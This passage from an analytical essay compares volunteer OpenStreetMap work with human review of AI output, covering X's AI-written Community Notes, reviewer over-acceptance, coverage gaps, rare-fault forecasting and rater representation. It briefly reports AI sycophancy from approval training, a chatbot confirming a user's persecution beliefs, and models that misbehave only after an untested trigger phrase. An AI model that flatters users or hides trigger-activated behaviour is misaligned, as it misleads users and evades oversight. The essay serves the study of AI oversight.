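| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The platform-wide figures are biased in favor of AI, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything. Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased against AI, because their AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, and later notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. On posts with both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first.

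To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the two tied in 71% of comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. This is decent evidence that volunteers like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but the advantage is small.

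### Approval and accuracy

Li and Bakker measured what raters thought of the notes, without checking whether the notes were true. Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources and neutral language. Raters who criticized a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether it was written by AI (24.0%) or a human (22.6%). A smaller share of the ratings on AI notes were critical, so raters may have marked them as incorrect less often overall.

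The critics also said a note wasn't needed in 36.6% of cases for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Volunteers who know how people talk online can spot such mistakes without research.

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. This is encouraging about the rating system, but X displayed those notes before it allowed AI-written ones. The result may not hold for notes by AI systems trained to win ratings. X's own AI system, the Community Writer, uses a model trained on what raters found helpful, and other models discard drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. If raters tend to approve of a certain kind of error, this training will favour it. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' approval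 and its answers became flattering.

Over-acceptance, in which a reviewer approves a wrong but plausible proposal, is hard to measure without knowing the right answer, and none of the mapping experiments above measured it. A test by Arora and colleagues gives a small estimate, although the reviewers were research annotators, not volunteers.

They wanted to reuse notes from X on Bluesky, another social network. Software searched Bluesky for posts that repeated a claim a note had corrected, and an AI model decided whether the note applied. Two annotators independently checked 186 of the proposed matches, discussed their disagreements, and accepted 135 (72.6%).

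In their published totals, both annotators initially approved 117 matches, both rejected 21, and they disagreed on 48. If their discussion changed only the split cases, they settled on 18 of those as correct and 30 as wrong. On that assumption, the annotators had initially approved wrong matches in 30 of 102 individual judgments (29%) and rejected correct ones in only 18 of 270 (7%).

The true rate of over-acceptance could be higher, because nobody revisited the matches that both annotators had approved, and the same two people gave the final answers. Arora and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to reading or attention errors. The software had already removed the obvious mismatches, so most of the remaining mistakes looked reasonable at first sight. Volunteers would face the same difficulty with any AI system that is usually right.

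### AI help for the reviewers

AI can also reduce the number of bad proposals that reach volunteers, as the Community Writer does. During four weeks in June 2026, 682,889 posts appeared in the largest feed open to AI writers. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note kept 116,649 of them. The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. Volunteers' ratings led X to display a note on 946.

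The system also monitors ratings as they arrive and deletes any note that looks unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings, so that nobody else spends time on it.

The Community Writer saved volunteers a lot of effort. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as all other writers combined. The number of notes displayed each day across the platform rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

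The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which human volunteers had written a successful note. After the model's first selection, 55.8% remained, so the model had discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that people had shown were worth correcting. This loss is visible because people can write notes on any post. If volunteers saw only the posts the AI had selected, nobody would know which ones it had missed.

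AI also creates more work to review. Arora and colleagues found that the number of submitted notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Total ratings hardly changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%. This is consistent with the gains that Miller and colleagues report, since good selection can produce more displayed notes from the same number of ratings. But if volunteers' time stays fixed, note writers will increasingly compete for it.

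In February 2026, X tried a closer form of cooperation, called Collaborative Notes. An AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI writes a new version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions up to early May. The feedback helped, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. The AI often acted on criticism of its sources, but adopted only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a personal value judgment.

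Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over between versions and notifying earlier raters. Collaborative notes may also have been written for harder posts, since 76.5% of those posts had no other note.

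A second AI could also do the checking. In a test by Arora and colleagues with equal numbers of good and bad matches, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol approved 65% of the good matches and 2.7% of the bad ones, so 96% of its approvals were correct. Most possible matches in real use are bad, so even a low error rate can produce many wrong approvals. If only one possible match in ten were good, the same rates would make about 73% of its approvals correct, which is close to what the full system achieved.

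The proposal under review can also mislead an AI reviewer. In one example, a Bluesky post said "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught, but did not name him. The proposed note was about a particular celebrity's apology. The model took the missing name from the note and classified the note as applicable. A volunteer who read the post first might have asked who "that guy" was.

### Work that takes days

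The review tasks so far are short. A validator typically spends four minutes on a map task, and a note on X is limited to 280 characters, excluding links. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, so a reviewer has to check whether each result is correct.

In mapping, checking a task takes roughly as long as drawing it. If the same were true of a 27-hour task, a volunteer giving an hour a week would need half a year to check one result. Even if checking took a tenth as long as the task itself, it would take almost three hours and probably require an expert.

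Checking a long calculation or computer program is harder to divide among many volunteers than checking a map. A mistake in one square of a map usually doesn't affect the next, so a map with a few bad squares is still useful. But one wrong step in a calculation or program can make everything after it wrong. If one of 100 steps is wrong and a volunteer checks ten at random, there is only a 10% chance that the wrong one is among them.

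Some long tasks are still easy to check. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can test a program or verify a formal proof however long it took to write. Developers can also ask a model to break its conclusions into short claims with sources, like those in Community Notes, so that a volunteer can often check within minutes whether a source supports a claim.

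This kind of review is less useful for finding what the model left out. In Li and Bakker's study, raters said the note missed key points in 38% of critical ratings of AI notes, about the same share as for human notes. Someone who reads a 280-character note next to the original post has a fair chance of noticing such an omission. With a 27-hour piece of research, volunteers could confirm that the model reported every cited source accurately and still not know that it had ignored the best evidence against its conclusion.

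## Completeness: the places and questions nobody looks at

Completeness is the share of what exists that somebody has recorded. Everything on a map can be accurate, and the map can still mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses in its centre and 1,000 on its outskirts, and volunteers have correctly mapped 900 in the centre and 100 on the outskirts. An aid agency that distributed tents in proportion to the mapped houses would send 90% of them to the centre, which has only half the houses.

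Researchers can't tell how complete a map is by checking only the houses it records. They also need to know how many houses exist, and the worst-mapped places often have no good official data to compare with.

### Estimating how many buildings are missing

In 2023, researchers used a computer model to get round this for 13,189 urban centres, home to about 3.5 billion people. They divided the centres into squares of one square kilometre. For about half the centres, they found either government building data or Microsoft's machine-drawn outlines. They trained the model on these squares to predict the total area that buildings cover, using population, night-time lights, land cover, main roads and the region's level of human development. The model could then make predictions for the other centres too. Dividing the building area in OSM by the predicted area gave an estimate of completeness. (The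 researchers compared areas because one dataset may show a terrace as a single building and another as ten.)

By this estimate, OSM had more than 80% of the building area in 1,848 centres and less than 20% in 9,163, which were home to 48% of the urban population. Average completeness was 24% overall, with regional averages ranging from 71% in Europe and Central Asia to 9% in South Asia. A city's average can also be misleading. In Las Vegas, mappers had covered a few neighbourhoods very well and left large parts of the city blank.

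In tests against reference data, the model's estimates of completeness were off by about seven percentage points on average. The real gaps may be larger, because Microsoft's software also misses buildings. The researchers had no reference data for China, so they couldn't say how uncertain their estimates were there.

### Uneven and clustered

The researchers measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if every city is equally complete to 1 if only one city has any buildings mapped. They found a value of 0.8, the same as if a fifth of the cities were equally well mapped and the rest had no buildings on the map.

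The Gini coefficient doesn't show whether the well-mapped cities lie close together. Moran's I does:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the completeness of city i and x̄ is the average across all n cities. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 if two cities are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and W is the sum of these weights. Two neighbours that are both above average, or both below it, raise Moran's I. For four cities in a row with completeness of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, Moran's I is 0.33. If the order is 90%, 10%, 90%, 10%, it drops to −1, although the Gini coefficient is 0.4 either way.

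Until 2014, mappers favoured cities near others that were already well mapped. Moran's I, a measure of geographic clustering, fell from 0.71 that year to 0.56 by 2023 as mapping spread to more distant places. But Moran's I and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, had both stopped improving by 2019, and the Gini coefficient has risen since 2021.

HeiGIT's *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data* repeats the estimates with data up to May 2024. Average completeness had risen by 2.8% since January 2023, a slower pace than in earlier years. Lagos in Nigeria gained the most among urban centres larger than 150 square kilometres.

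Total counts don't show these gaps. *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025), a student dissertation, counted about 643 million buildings in OSM, and mappers could add millions more without adding any in the blank cities.

### What directed mapping achieves

*The evolution of humanitarian mapping within the OpenStreetMap community* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2021) compared where people live with where mappers had worked up to May 2020. It grouped regions by human development, an index of health, education and income. Regions with low or medium development had 46% of the world's people, but 28% of the buildings and 16% of the roads that mappers had added. Regions with very high development had 20% of the people, but 60% of the mapped buildings and 65% of the mapped roads. The number of buildings per person varies, so these shares don't measure completeness directly, but that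 variation alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Humanitarian mapping had the opposite pattern, because organisers choose the areas. About 83% of the buildings that volunteers added through the Tasking Manager were in regions with low or medium development. In the 2023 estimates, humanitarian projects accounted for more than half of all building edits in sub-Saharan Africa. Cities in the least developed regions were also more complete, on average, than cities in regions with high development, though much less complete than cities in the very high group. This comparison probably overstates the effect of humanitarian mapping, because the high group includes much of China, where the law prevents OSM mapping. Even so, assigning areas to volunteers seems to have greatly changed where they mapped.

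Organisers often choose areas after a disaster, and volunteers follow the news. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, up to 1,900 people added more than a million buildings in a month. In 2017, an earthquake in Mexico and two hurricanes drew over 5,700 people, who added about two million buildings. In Laos and Cambodia, volunteers added almost everything in one short burst. HeiGIT sees similar signs of single campaigns in many of the least developed cities, where completeness has stayed fairly constant. But a map that nobody updates becomes less complete as the city changes.

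Herfort and colleagues suggest that organisers ask "Where is mapping needed?" instead of counting how much mapping took place. They also recommend building up local communities that can maintain the map after a campaign ends.

That takes money as well as volunteers. *YouthMappers after USAID Funding Cuts* (Birkenes, 2026) reports that the American aid agency USAID was the main funder of YouthMappers, a network of student mapping groups, until it withdrew its support in February 2025. The groups lost most of the funded opportunities the network had offered them. HOT lost less. In *Impact of the USA's foreign aid obliteration?*, a discussion on the OSM community forum, a member of HOT's staff wrote that USAID's closure had cost it only a couple of per cent of its funding, but had also ended its plans to seek more from the American government. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data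 availability on HDX in 2025* reports that data on roads and health facilities remained available and up to date that year, which it attributes to HOT's crowdsourcing. Existing projects may have delayed the effects of the cuts, so it is too early to say that mapping doesn't depend on this money.

### When volunteers look for gaps

Organisers could also ask volunteers to find the gaps. Ullah, Lautenbach and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Completeness of OpenStreetMap Building Footprints Using MapSwipe* (2023), with satellite images of Tokyo, Taipei, Medellín and the island of Siros. MapSwipe showed OSM's building outlines in blue over each image tile. Volunteers tapped once if the outlines covered every building, twice if any building lacked an outline, and not at all if the tile had no buildings.

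Nine people took part, and at least five judged each of the 4,797 tiles. The most common answer became the tile's label, and a tie counted as "incomplete". Three experts carefully classified the same tiles for comparison.

The experts found 2,613 incomplete tiles. The volunteers recognised 2,201 of these but called 368 (14%) complete. They called only 59 of the 1,588 complete tiles (4%) incomplete. About one in five of the tiles that volunteers called complete still had buildings missing.

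Most of the missed gaps were in tiles where OSM already showed many buildings. Three missing houses among sixty are much harder to notice than a village with no outlines at all. In Tokyo, volunteers judged 54% of the tiles with buildings to be incomplete, while the experts judged 65% to be. On Siros, where the outlines didn't line up with the image, volunteers recognised only 60% of the incomplete tiles.

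The app may have contributed to the errors. Volunteers averaged 0.38 seconds per tile, and "incomplete" required one more tap than "complete". Ullah and colleagues think a larger group would make fewer mistakes, though it wouldn't help with tiles that look finished to most people. Reviewers of AI test questions might well have the same trouble, since a long list can look complete even when it lacks an important subject.

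### People rate what they happen to ask

Arena's visitors choose their own questions, much as hobby mappers choose their own streets. The site, then called LMArena, released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still calls this the latest public release. The votes cover 126 languages, but *mR3* (2025) reports that 52% are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese.

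That leaves about 26% of the votes for the other 122 languages, or fewer than 300 each on average. The release covers 53 models and each vote compares two, so a model would appear in about 11 votes in a typical one of these languages. The standard error of its win rate would then be about 15 percentage points, far too large for a useful ranking.

The gaps matter because voters in different languages don't always agree. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compared Arena's four most common languages and found that, for some pairs of models, the preferred model changed with the language. A single ranking mostly reflects what people want from answers in English.

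Other collections lean towards English too. English makes up 58.3% of the data in *Search Arena* (2025), which tested models that search the web. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 older conversations from Arena's site and found 76.3% were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arena's newer votes are more varied, though part of the difference may come from how the two datasets were put together.

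Coverage of subjects is also uneven. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that programming accounts for about 30% of Arena's prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined public preference datasets, not all of which come from human raters. An automatic check rated 95–98% of the material safe, and most of the datasets were 96–99% English. The paper found no significant link between either property and how well models performed after training. But a model can do well on general tests and still handle a rare, dangerous request badly, and these datasets contain few examples of such requests.

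### Why silence is not approval

A blank area in OSM may be empty, or it may be a place that nobody has mapped. An AI answer without a rating is just as ambiguous, and most answers have none. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software that analysed the tone of their next message found signs of dissatisfaction in about 7% of turns.

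In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, but only 65 clicks on the dislike button. Some people may have repeated a question because they wanted another version of a good answer. Still, if the developers had relied on the button alone, they would have missed nearly all the signs of trouble.

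Satisfied users are often silent too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, since people often leave once they have what they need. A developer therefore can't treat silence as a complaint either.

Reports are especially unlikely when a fault is rare. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and one affected user in 100 reports it, the developer can expect only one report for every ten million conversations. If users can't recognise the fault, there may be no reports at all. For example, an AI-written program may do what its user wanted while leaving a password where a stranger could find it.

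The people affected by a problem may even approve of it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without reading the users' messages themselves. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, such as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

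### Assigning questions and recruiting people

The organisers of an AI feedback project could divide up languages and subjects as the Tasking Manager divides up land. Twenty languages and 15 subjects would make 300 combinations, or 15,000 conversations at 50 for each combination. The organisers could see which combinations still lacked feedback and direct volunteers to them. Humanitarian mapping suggests that this would improve coverage, although nobody seems to have tested it for AI feedback on a similar scale.

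Volunteers would need clear assignments, because they tend to ignore optional suggestions. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public website for comparing AI models, where visitors use the ready-made prompts for less than 6% of queries. Even with an assignment, though, someone pretending to need medical advice may not ask the follow-up questions that a worried patient would.

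Recruiting people who already have the missing questions avoids that problem. The French site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 without paying its users. About 89% of its data is in French, compared with only 1.5% of an earlier public collection from Arena's site, so in this case recruitment filled a gap in language.

The site's data still had gaps in subject matter because people chose their own questions. Science and technology made up 17.7% of the site's topic labels and education 14.3%, but health only 3.2%. Termignon and colleagues think heavy use in schools and universities may explain part of this. They also leave about 5% of conversations out of the published data because software has detected personal information in them. This is sensible, but it may remove some of the conversations that most need checking, since Sharma and colleagues found that the problems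 they studied were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

### Sampling conversations at random

Reviewers can also examine a random sample of real conversations, whether or not the users gave feedback. They can then find faults that users didn't notice, provided the reviewers can recognise them. Users have to consent, or the project needs a way to protect their privacy.

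The size of a sample limits which faults reviewers are likely to find. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Checking that sample would take 200 hours at four minutes per conversation, which is roughly how long a validator spends on a map task. If the fault occurs once in a million conversations, reviewers would need to check three million for the same chance of finding it, which would take 200,000 hours.

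Reviewers can save time by concentrating on riskier subjects. Suppose a fault occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, and half the cases are in personal advice, which makes up 5% of conversations. The rate within personal advice is then one in 100, so reviewing 300 of those conversations gives a 95% chance of finding a case. But the other half of the cases are elsewhere, so some of the sample should still come from all subjects.

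### Estimating the faults nobody has found

The model of missing buildings could predict what OSM lacked because the researchers had trained it on building data from outside OSM. There is no comparable list of all the faults in an AI system, but the reports themselves give some information about how many faults remain unreported. If most reports describe faults already reported by other people, probably few common faults are left to find. If nearly every report describes a new fault, many more probably remain.

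Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply a standard formula for this to software testing:

estimated share of undiscovered faults = s / n

Here n is the total number of reports and s is the number of faults that appear in exactly one of them. If 12 of 200 reports describe faults that nobody else reported, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new fault is 6%, assuming it comes from the same population of users. The estimate doesn't measure how many faults remain or how serious they are.

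The formula gives a cautious estimate only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of trials. The formula also needs data on what users encounter. If most people don't recognise a fault, it will rarely appear in the reports, and the estimate will be too low.

Developers can look for rare behaviour before users meet it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a set of test questions that might draw out a harmful answer. For each question, they measure the probability p that the model will give one. Even a question that nearly always gets a safe answer may have a small p. They convert each probability into a score:

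score = −log(−log p)

They then look at the ten highest scores. With many kinds of data, the highest score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so they can extend the trend to larger sets of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the trend in scores gives a chance of about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

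Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to predict the greatest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. That is precise enough to show a developer that a model may be unsafe in wide use even if it gave no harmful answers in testing.

The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and the testers must decide in advance which behaviour to look for. Volunteers could help with both problems by contributing questions in languages and from situations that the developer doesn't know well. But if a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase that neither users nor testers have typed, their feedback can't reveal it, and the forecasts may miss it too.

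## Representation: who contributes and whose judgment counts

A project can cover every place and subject and still depend on the judgment of an unusual group of people. A few contributors may do most of the work (participation inequality), or the contributors may differ from the people the result affects (unrepresentativeness).

Unequal participation and an unrepresentative group can each occur without the other. If 100 young engineers each rate ten answers from a chatbot meant for pensioners, they share the work equally but don't represent the chatbot's users. If 100 pensioners take part instead and five of them submit nearly all the ratings, the ratings may not represent the views of the whole group.

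### A few people do most of the mapping

Ma, Sandberg and Jiang (2015), in *Characterizing the Heterogeneity of the OpenStreetMap Data and Community*, counted 268,227 accounts that had created or edited anything in OpenStreetMap by February 2013. About 5% had contributed more than the average account. Their published averages imply that this 5% made about 96% of all contributions, and that 307 accounts made more than half.

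Bulk uploads of official data account for some of this concentration. Das, Hecht and Gergle (2019), in *The Gendered Geography of Contributions to OpenStreetMap*, examined about a billion edits to points on the American map and excluded 91% of them as probably automated, because they came in very large or very fast batches. The remaining edits were just as unevenly spread, with the 2,000 most active of some 62,000 contributors making 95% of them.

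The same pattern appears in small, specialised parts of the map. Weigell (2023), in *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, studied roadside crosses in Bavaria. Each of the state's seven districts had more than 100 contributors, yet the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. The highest value, in Upper Franconia, is what would result if one or two of the district's 144 contributors had mapped every cross. For post boxes, the range was 0.91 to 0.97.

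Weigell points out that one mapper might care about a cross as a religious object and another as a monument, so a map by one person tends to reflect one point of view. Having more contributors makes a variety of views more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Humanitarian mapping relies more on newcomers. Herrera-Murillo and colleagues analysed Tasking Manager data and found that beginners (people with fewer than 250 changesets) made up 91% of contributors and carried out 51% of the mapping sessions. The few advanced mappers carried out 42%. On projects of moderate difficulty, the beginners' share of sessions fell to 29%. These figures probably understate what beginners did, because the researchers knew each person's level only at the time of data collection, and some advanced mappers will have started as beginners.

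AI tools could make participation more unequal. Herrera-Murillo and colleagues cite a study of volunteers introduced to Rapid, the editor that proposes machine-drawn buildings and roads. On average, these volunteers contributed 8.1% less per week than others, but the most experienced contributed more.

### Women, men and the dispute over tags

The OpenStreetMap Foundation (2020), the non-profit that supports OSM, acknowledges that nobody knows how many women edit the map, because the project doesn't record gender. Surveys from the early 2010s put women at 3–4% of contributors. Das and colleagues tried to infer the gender of the 2,000 most active editors in their American data from names, photographs and social media profiles. They succeeded for 1,105, of whom 57 (5%) were women.

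*Quantifying gendered participation in OpenStreetMap* (Gardner, Mooney and colleagues, 2019) surveyed mappers directly, and 38 of the 293 usable replies (13%) came from women. This figure is higher than Das and colleagues' but doesn't necessarily mean that more women had joined. Das and colleagues looked only at very active editors, while a survey about demographics may have particularly interested women. Samples in this field remain small, partly because most mappers are known only by a username. *Diagnosing spatial and temporal biases of OSM contributors* (Shin, Gardner and Solomon, 2025) had data on 265 people.

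Some researchers argue that the shortage of women has affected which places get their own tag. Das and colleagues summarise a 2013 study by Stephens, who found that proposed tags for places such as childcare centres and hospices were voted down or lapsed without a vote. A tag for swinger clubs passed with no votes against, and OSM already had tags for brothels, nightclubs and strip clubs.

Some mappers blamed the childcare proposal itself, saying it hadn't explained how childcare differed from the existing kindergarten tag and that its author could have revised it and held another vote. The result also had a limited effect. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal process*, a vote changes only the wiki's documentation, and mappers can still use a tag that failed. The editors in the American study had made 367 edits to places tagged as childcare. Still, people are more likely to find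 a documented tag and use it consistently.

Cámara (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, analysed every tagging proposal and found that 59 prolific users, mostly men from Europe and North America, dominate the approvals. Voters also disproportionately opposed proposals for places associated with women. The reason isn't established, since some of these proposals may have had practical faults like those alleged in the childcare case. A small group can easily decide these votes because few people vote on each proposal. *OSMtaggingR* (2026), a dataset of the process, contains 8,487 votes on 724 proposals, or about 12 per proposal.

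### Do women and men map different things?

Das and colleagues compared edits to places that geographers associate with women, such as childcare centres and nursing homes, with edits to places associated with men, such as strip clubs and barber shops. Of the edits to these two groups of places, 86% of men's and 68% of women's were to places associated with women. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly mapped places connected with their own lives, in which case a shortage of women would leave predictable gaps in the map.

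That 68% comes from only 88 edits, and the difference had only borderline statistical significance when the researchers compared individual mappers instead of edits. So the study is better evidence against a simple rule than for its reverse. Das and colleagues suggest that mapping a place takes little personal knowledge. A woman can add a barber shop she has never entered, because its name and location are visible from the street.

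Gardner and colleagues found that men were more active on all 19 measures. But they found no significant difference in the kinds of object that men and women mapped, in how often they created or changed things, or in the categories of tag they used. The tag categories were broad, and one included both nightclubs and childcare centres. With only 38 women, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

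Men and women differed more clearly in where they mapped. Das and colleagues compared edits in the most rural and most urban quarters of American counties. The rural quarter received 7.4% of the men's edits in these counties and 1.9% of the women's. *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’* finds that most mappers keep to the same kinds of region for as long as they contribute. A project that lacks data on certain places therefore can't expect its existing members to start mapping them.

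These results probably don't carry over to preference votes. A barber shop is in the same place whoever maps it, but a vote records the voter's own reaction, so the make-up of the group should matter more for votes than for maps.

### Local knowledge and remote tracing

Most humanitarian mappers whose location is known work on places far from home. Averaged across projects, about 64% of them came from outside the regions that HOT's hubs serve, and about a third were in the United States, Britain or the Netherlands. For projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, only 5% of these mappers came from the region.

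But only 29% of contributors gave a country. If we treat the 64% as a simple share of those people, the share of all contributors from outside HOT's regions could be anywhere from about 18% to 89%, depending on where the others live.

Whether local mappers do better work is disputed. Herrera-Murillo and colleagues cite several studies that associate local mapping with higher quality and richer detail. Yet in their own data, validators rejected fewer tasks from mappers in other regions:

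| Location of the person who marked the task as mapped | Share of tasks | Rejected at first check |
|---|---|---|
| Another region | 35.8% | 2.9% |
| Same country as the project | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Same region, different country | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Unknown | 41.9% | 5.5% |

After the researchers adjusted for experience, difficulty, priority and other factors, remote mappers still had lower odds of rejection, a little over half those of mappers in the country being mapped.

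The missing locations could explain the difference in the raw figures. If everyone in the "unknown" row lived in another region, the rejection rate for remote mappers would rise to 4.3%, almost the same as for mappers in the project's country. If they all lived in the project's country, the rate for mappers there would rise to 5.2%, and the gap would widen.

Another problem is that the remote mappers with a known location may be unusually skilled, because experienced mappers are more likely to fill in their profiles. The adjustment for experience used only three levels, and the top one starts at 500 changesets, so someone with 500 counted the same as someone with 50,000.

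Validators also assess only part of what a local mapper can offer. Most tasks involve tracing buildings or roads from an image, which an experienced mapper can do from anywhere. Someone who lives nearby may know that one of the buildings is a clinic and what people call it, but that knowledge doesn't help their work pass validation if the task requires only outlines. The studies that favour local mappers and the Tasking Manager figures could therefore both be right, because they measure different skills.

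A similar division would make sense for AI feedback, although the mapping studies don't test it. A reviewer anywhere can check whether a chatbot's answer about a Kenyan clinic matches the source it cites, but someone in the neighbourhood is more likely to know that the clinic closed last year.

### When the busiest raters disagree with the rest

Participation inequality can change the result of a vote. Suppose 100 people compare answers from two AI models, A and B:

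| Raters | Ratings each | Ratings for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 busy people | 90 | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| 90 occasional raters | 1 | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All 100 people | | 747 of 990 (75%) |

If we pool the ratings, A wins easily with 75%. But if we first work out how often each person favours A and then average over the 100 people, A gets only 35%:

(10 × 80% + 90 × 30%) / 100 = 35%

The ten busy people supplied 91% of the ratings, so the pooled figure mostly reports their opinion. It would do no harm if they had the same preferences as everyone else. In general, the gap between the two figures is:

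pooled share − average person's share = covariance(ratings given, preference for A) / average number of ratings

The covariance is positive if people who rate more also tend to like A more, negative if they tend to like it less, and zero if there is no such link. Here it is about 4.0, and the average person gave 9.9 ratings, so the gap is 4.0/9.9, or about 40 percentage points. A project can calculate this gap from its own records. If the gap is large, collecting more ratings in the same way won't close it.

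The American map edits followed a similar pattern. Das and colleagues compared edits in the poorest and wealthiest counties. Of the women's edits in these two groups, 19% were in the poorest counties, compared with 10% of the men's. But when they compared individual mappers, they found no significant difference between women and men. A few very active women may have produced most of the gap in the totals.

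The share of edits describes the map, which is made up of edits, while the average per person describes the mappers. Likewise, pooled ratings suit a developer who wants to know how often a model satisfies its users, provided each rating comes from a typical use. A developer who wants to know which model most people prefer should count each person equally.

A drawback of counting people equally is that an occasional rater's single click counts as much as a busy rater's 90 considered judgments. Equal counting also doesn't make the group of raters representative. If all 100 people are engineers, the 35% describes only engineers.

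### Skill for facts, representation for values

For a factual question, it makes sense to give more weight to people who are usually right. If raters' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses at random gets zero. Five of the 60% raters can't outvote the 90% rater, but six can. The weights should depend on the subject, since someone who traces roofs accurately may know nothing about local street names. Organisers can estimate the weights from test items with known answers.

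This method doesn't work for questions of value. For example, there is no answer key for whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving person with religious language, so there is no p to estimate. Weighting people by their agreement with an expert would only give the expert extra votes. On such questions, a judgment may count because of who gives it, a role Coyne calls authority. When it does, the contributors need to represent the people affected.

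If some groups are scarce among the contributors, organisers can give their members more weight:

weight = group's share of the people affected / group's share of the contributors

Suppose the 57 women and 1,048 men in the American mapping study had voted on a question that affected women and men equally. To give the two groups equal influence, each woman's vote would need a weight of about 9.7 and each man's 0.53. The result would be no more precise than one from a balanced sample of about 216 people, because half of it would depend on only 57 women. Weighting also can't make these women, who are unusually keen mappers, typical of women in general, and it can't represent a group that has no members among the contributors.

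Organisers also have to choose the groups, which is a value judgment. If they gave Italy and India equal weight, each Italian would count about 25 times as much as each Indian, but Italians would hardly affect the result if countries were weighted by population.

Many questions about AI mix facts and values. A reviewer who objects to an answer about a medicine may think the dose is wrong, or that a chatbot shouldn't discuss doses at all. Asking about these separately would let pharmacists settle the dose and a representative group judge what the chatbot should discuss.

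### Community Alignment

Paying people makes it easier to control who takes part and how much each person does. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset for which 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons. The mean of about 65 comparisons per annotator is close to the median of 67, so the work can't have been nearly as concentrated as it is in OSM.

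The annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, they chose the best of four answers to either a set question or one of their own. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 set questions, so researchers can see how much opinions differ on the same question. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The full group isn't demographically balanced, but the dataset includes subsets for each country, totalling 2,215 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

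The researchers also ran a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values. The answers differed in whether they were more religious and traditional or more secular, or in whether they emphasised personal freedom or security. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers put the same questions to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

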